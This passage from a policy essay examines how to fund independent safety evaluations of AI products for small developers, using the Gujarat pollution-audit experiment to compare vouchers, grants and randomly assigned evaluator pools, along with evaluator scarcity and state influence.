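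SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an approved evaluator. If a developer does hire one, the evaluator can charge a reasonable market rate but can't accept terms that make payment depend on the results. The bill also requires evaluators to have enough technical expertise and to remain free from the developer's control. The state will have to draw up procedures for suspending evaluators that misrepresent their work or have serious conflicts of interest.

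The ban on fees that depend on results is worth having, but it solves only part of the problem. An evaluator that charges $20,000 whether a product passes or fails still has $60,000 at stake if the developer will return for its next three releases only after a good report. Gujarat's old system also had qualifications, certificates and the threat of a ban, yet most violations went unreported.

California's evaluators may care more about their reputations than Gujarat's auditors did. Hospitals and banks could learn which evaluators miss serious flaws and stop trusting their reports. But credit rating agencies had valuable reputations too, and Duflo and colleagues cite research that found biased ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Reputation works best when customers soon find out that a report was wrong, and a dangerous AI flaw may stay hidden for years.

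SB 813 gives developers a modest legal reason to get audited. In a lawsuit over harm caused by an AI product, a developer's audit under a recognised standard is relevant but doesn't settle the case. If a small firm had a 4% chance each year of a $500,000 lawsuit, and an audit cut its chance of losing from 50% to 40%, the audit would save it an average of $2,000 a year, far less than most audits cost.

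The law provides no money to help small firms pay for audits. It does direct the state to avoid duplicate work where practicable, for instance by accepting an audit that a firm has already bought to satisfy similar rules. That could save a small firm the cost of a second audit. The agency can also consult start-ups, among other groups, although large companies can more easily spare an engineer for the meetings.

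### Where pooled money could come from

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues raised the money for the central fund themselves. They proposed that the regulator later charge plants to pay for audits and re-checks. They argued that this would be a small change, because the regulator already charged plants for taking its own samples. The main addition would be a penalty for plants that didn't pay.

Charging small AI firms the full cost in the same way would keep evaluators independent but wouldn't make audits more affordable. To subsidise them, the fund would need money from taxpayers or larger companies.

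Anthropic's June 2026 framework would require large developers, but not small ones, to engage independent evaluators. It could be combined with a levy on the companies it covers. A levy of 0.01% of revenue would raise $2 million a year from a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue. The law would have to keep the companies that pay the most from gaining influence over the reviews, as with the FDA's device fees.

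AI companies have already pooled some money voluntarily. In October 2023 the Frontier Model Forum announced an AI Safety Fund of more than $10 million, funded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists. The fund gives grants to independent researchers, particularly to develop new ways of evaluating and red-teaming advanced models. This makes researchers less dependent on a single company, but the fund doesn't pay for small developers' audits. The companies can also stop contributing at any time, which a levy wouldn't allow.

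Insurers could also fund the evaluations. Because they pay for accidents, they have a better reason than the developer to choose a strict evaluator. But they might not publish the findings, since that would help rival insurers set their prices.

### Vouchers, grants and pools

The state could pay evaluators in three main ways. It could give small firms vouchers to spend with any approved evaluator, give grants to evaluators that test small firms for free, or create a pool that assigns each firm an evaluator and pays the bill.

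The costs below are for 100 ten-day tests at £1,600 a day. The pool figure also includes fully repeating one test in five, the same proportion as in Gujarat, and £800 a test for administration.

| | Voucher | Grant to the evaluator | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who matches firms and evaluators | The firm | The evaluator or the funder | The pool, at random among qualified evaluators |
| Main threat to independence | Firms look for lenient evaluators | Evaluators try to please the funder | The pool's managers favour certain evaluators |
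| Cost of 100 tests | £1.6 million | £1.6 million, or £2 million if staff are busy only 80% of the time | £2 million |
| Fit for small firms | Good if the firm can judge evaluators | Good if the grant reserves places for them | Good if the evaluator knows the product's field |

A budget of £1.6 million would pay for 100 tests through vouchers or 80 through the pool. Suppose one product in five has a severe flaw, and every test finds it. Evaluators would then find 20 flaws under the voucher scheme and 16 under the pool. If evaluators chosen by the firms kept quiet about more than four of their 20, or a fifth, and those in the pool reported everything, the pool would reveal more flaws. Under Gujarat's old system, auditors left far more than a fifth of violations unreported.

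A developer that has a product tested privately, to learn what to fix, has no reason to want a lenient evaluator. Vouchers are the best choice for these tests because they are cheap and the firm knows what help it needs. The Gujarat experiment is much more relevant when the developer plans to show the report to a hospital, a regulator or a judge, and those tests should go through a pool.

The pool could charge each firm a fixed £4,000, which would cut its net cost to £16,000 a test, so £1.6 million would again pay for 100 tests. The fee would also discourage firms that have no real use for a test. It wouldn't affect the evaluator's independence, because the firm would pay the same amount whatever the result and couldn't switch evaluators.

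Grants are most useful for work that no single firm would buy, such as a set of medical questions that many evaluators could reuse. They suit individual audits less well, because an evaluator with a grant and a free choice of clients may prefer a famous model, which will bring it more attention, to an AI pharmacy assistant similar to many others.

### Can anyone re-check a red-team test?

Gujarat's re-checks worked because two people who measure the same chimney a few days apart should get similar numbers. Two red teams, however, can both do honest work and find different flaws. If evaluators were paid for matching findings, the better team could therefore earn less, and paying them for each flaw would encourage them to report trivial ones.

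A pool could use known flaws instead. Duflo and colleagues describe a theoretical idea from the economist David Rahman, in which an employer secretly adds $20 to a cash register to see whether the cashier reports the surplus. They considered this impractical for pollution because the regulator would have to ask plants to pollute more. It is much easier with software, since the pool could plant faults in a private copy of the product without exposing customers to them.

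Suppose the pool hides five faults in a copy of the pharmacy assistant, and the evaluator finds four of them along with 12 faults that were already there. If the planted faults are about as hard to find as the real ones, the evaluator has found around 80% of the real faults, and about three remain. An evaluator that found none of the five would need to explain why, even if it had written a long report.

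This would also help a customer interpret a clean report. However, someone has to design realistic faults, and evaluators will learn to recognise any that the pool reuses. The method also measures only whether evaluators find flaws. To check that they report the flaws they find, the pool would have to compare their notes with the final report.

### Too few evaluators

The most practical objection to pooled funding is that evaluators are already scarce, and re-checks would use up some of their time.

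Testing ordinary products would require a manageable number of people. A programme of 500 ten-day tests a year, with a fifth repeated, would take 6,000 working days, or about 27 full-time staff. A pool that promised several years of work at a fair price could give evaluators a reason to hire and train these staff. In Gujarat, more auditors applied to the new system than it needed, partly because it paid nearly twice the usual price. This suggests that skilled people may return to a market when they can earn enough from honest work.

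The reply is weaker for small laboratories that train potentially dangerous models. Their evaluators need rare skills in areas such as biology, and the largest AI companies can outbid almost any public fund for people with those skills. A pool could reserve these evaluators for the few developers that need them most and assign them for more than a year at a time. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments for complicated audits, because auditors waste a lot of effort if they have to learn a new client's affairs every year.

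Random assignment also helps less when very few organisations are qualified. If only two can test a biology model and one of them advises a competitor, only the other can be assigned. Keeping that evaluator honest would then depend mostly on re-checks and planted faults.

### State influence and reluctant firms

A state-run pool could replace one conflict of interest with another. A government might exclude an evaluator that criticised a favoured company, or press for lenient reports on products that its hospitals use. Evaluators that earned most of their income from the pool would find it hard to resist this pressure.

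Gujarat's software partly solves this, because officials can't steer a case to a friendly auditor when a computer assigns it. But officials could still influence which evaluators qualify and what the tests cover. It would be safer to give those decisions to a separate body, set the pool's budget several years at a time, and let evaluators publish their methods and any disagreement with the pool. Evaluators should also be free to take other clients, so that losing the pool's work wouldn't ruin them.

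Firms might also refuse to join the pool. A start-up may not want a stranger examining its product, particularly one that also works for a competitor. The pool could let a firm reject an evaluator for a specific conflict of interest, but not choose the replacement. Some firms would still stay away because they expected a bad result. If audits are voluntary, as in California, no method of payment can force these firms to join, although a hospital could refuse to buy from them.

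A pool could set stricter terms for the small firms that do join than METR could get from OpenAI and Anthropic. Those companies didn't need METR's money, so METR had to negotiate for access and accept their right to redact. A start-up that wants a £20,000 test for £4,000 has less bargaining power. The pool could require it to give the evaluator full access and to limit redactions to trade secrets, personal data and details that would help an attacker. The pool could also have someone other than the start-up decide whether each redaction was justified.
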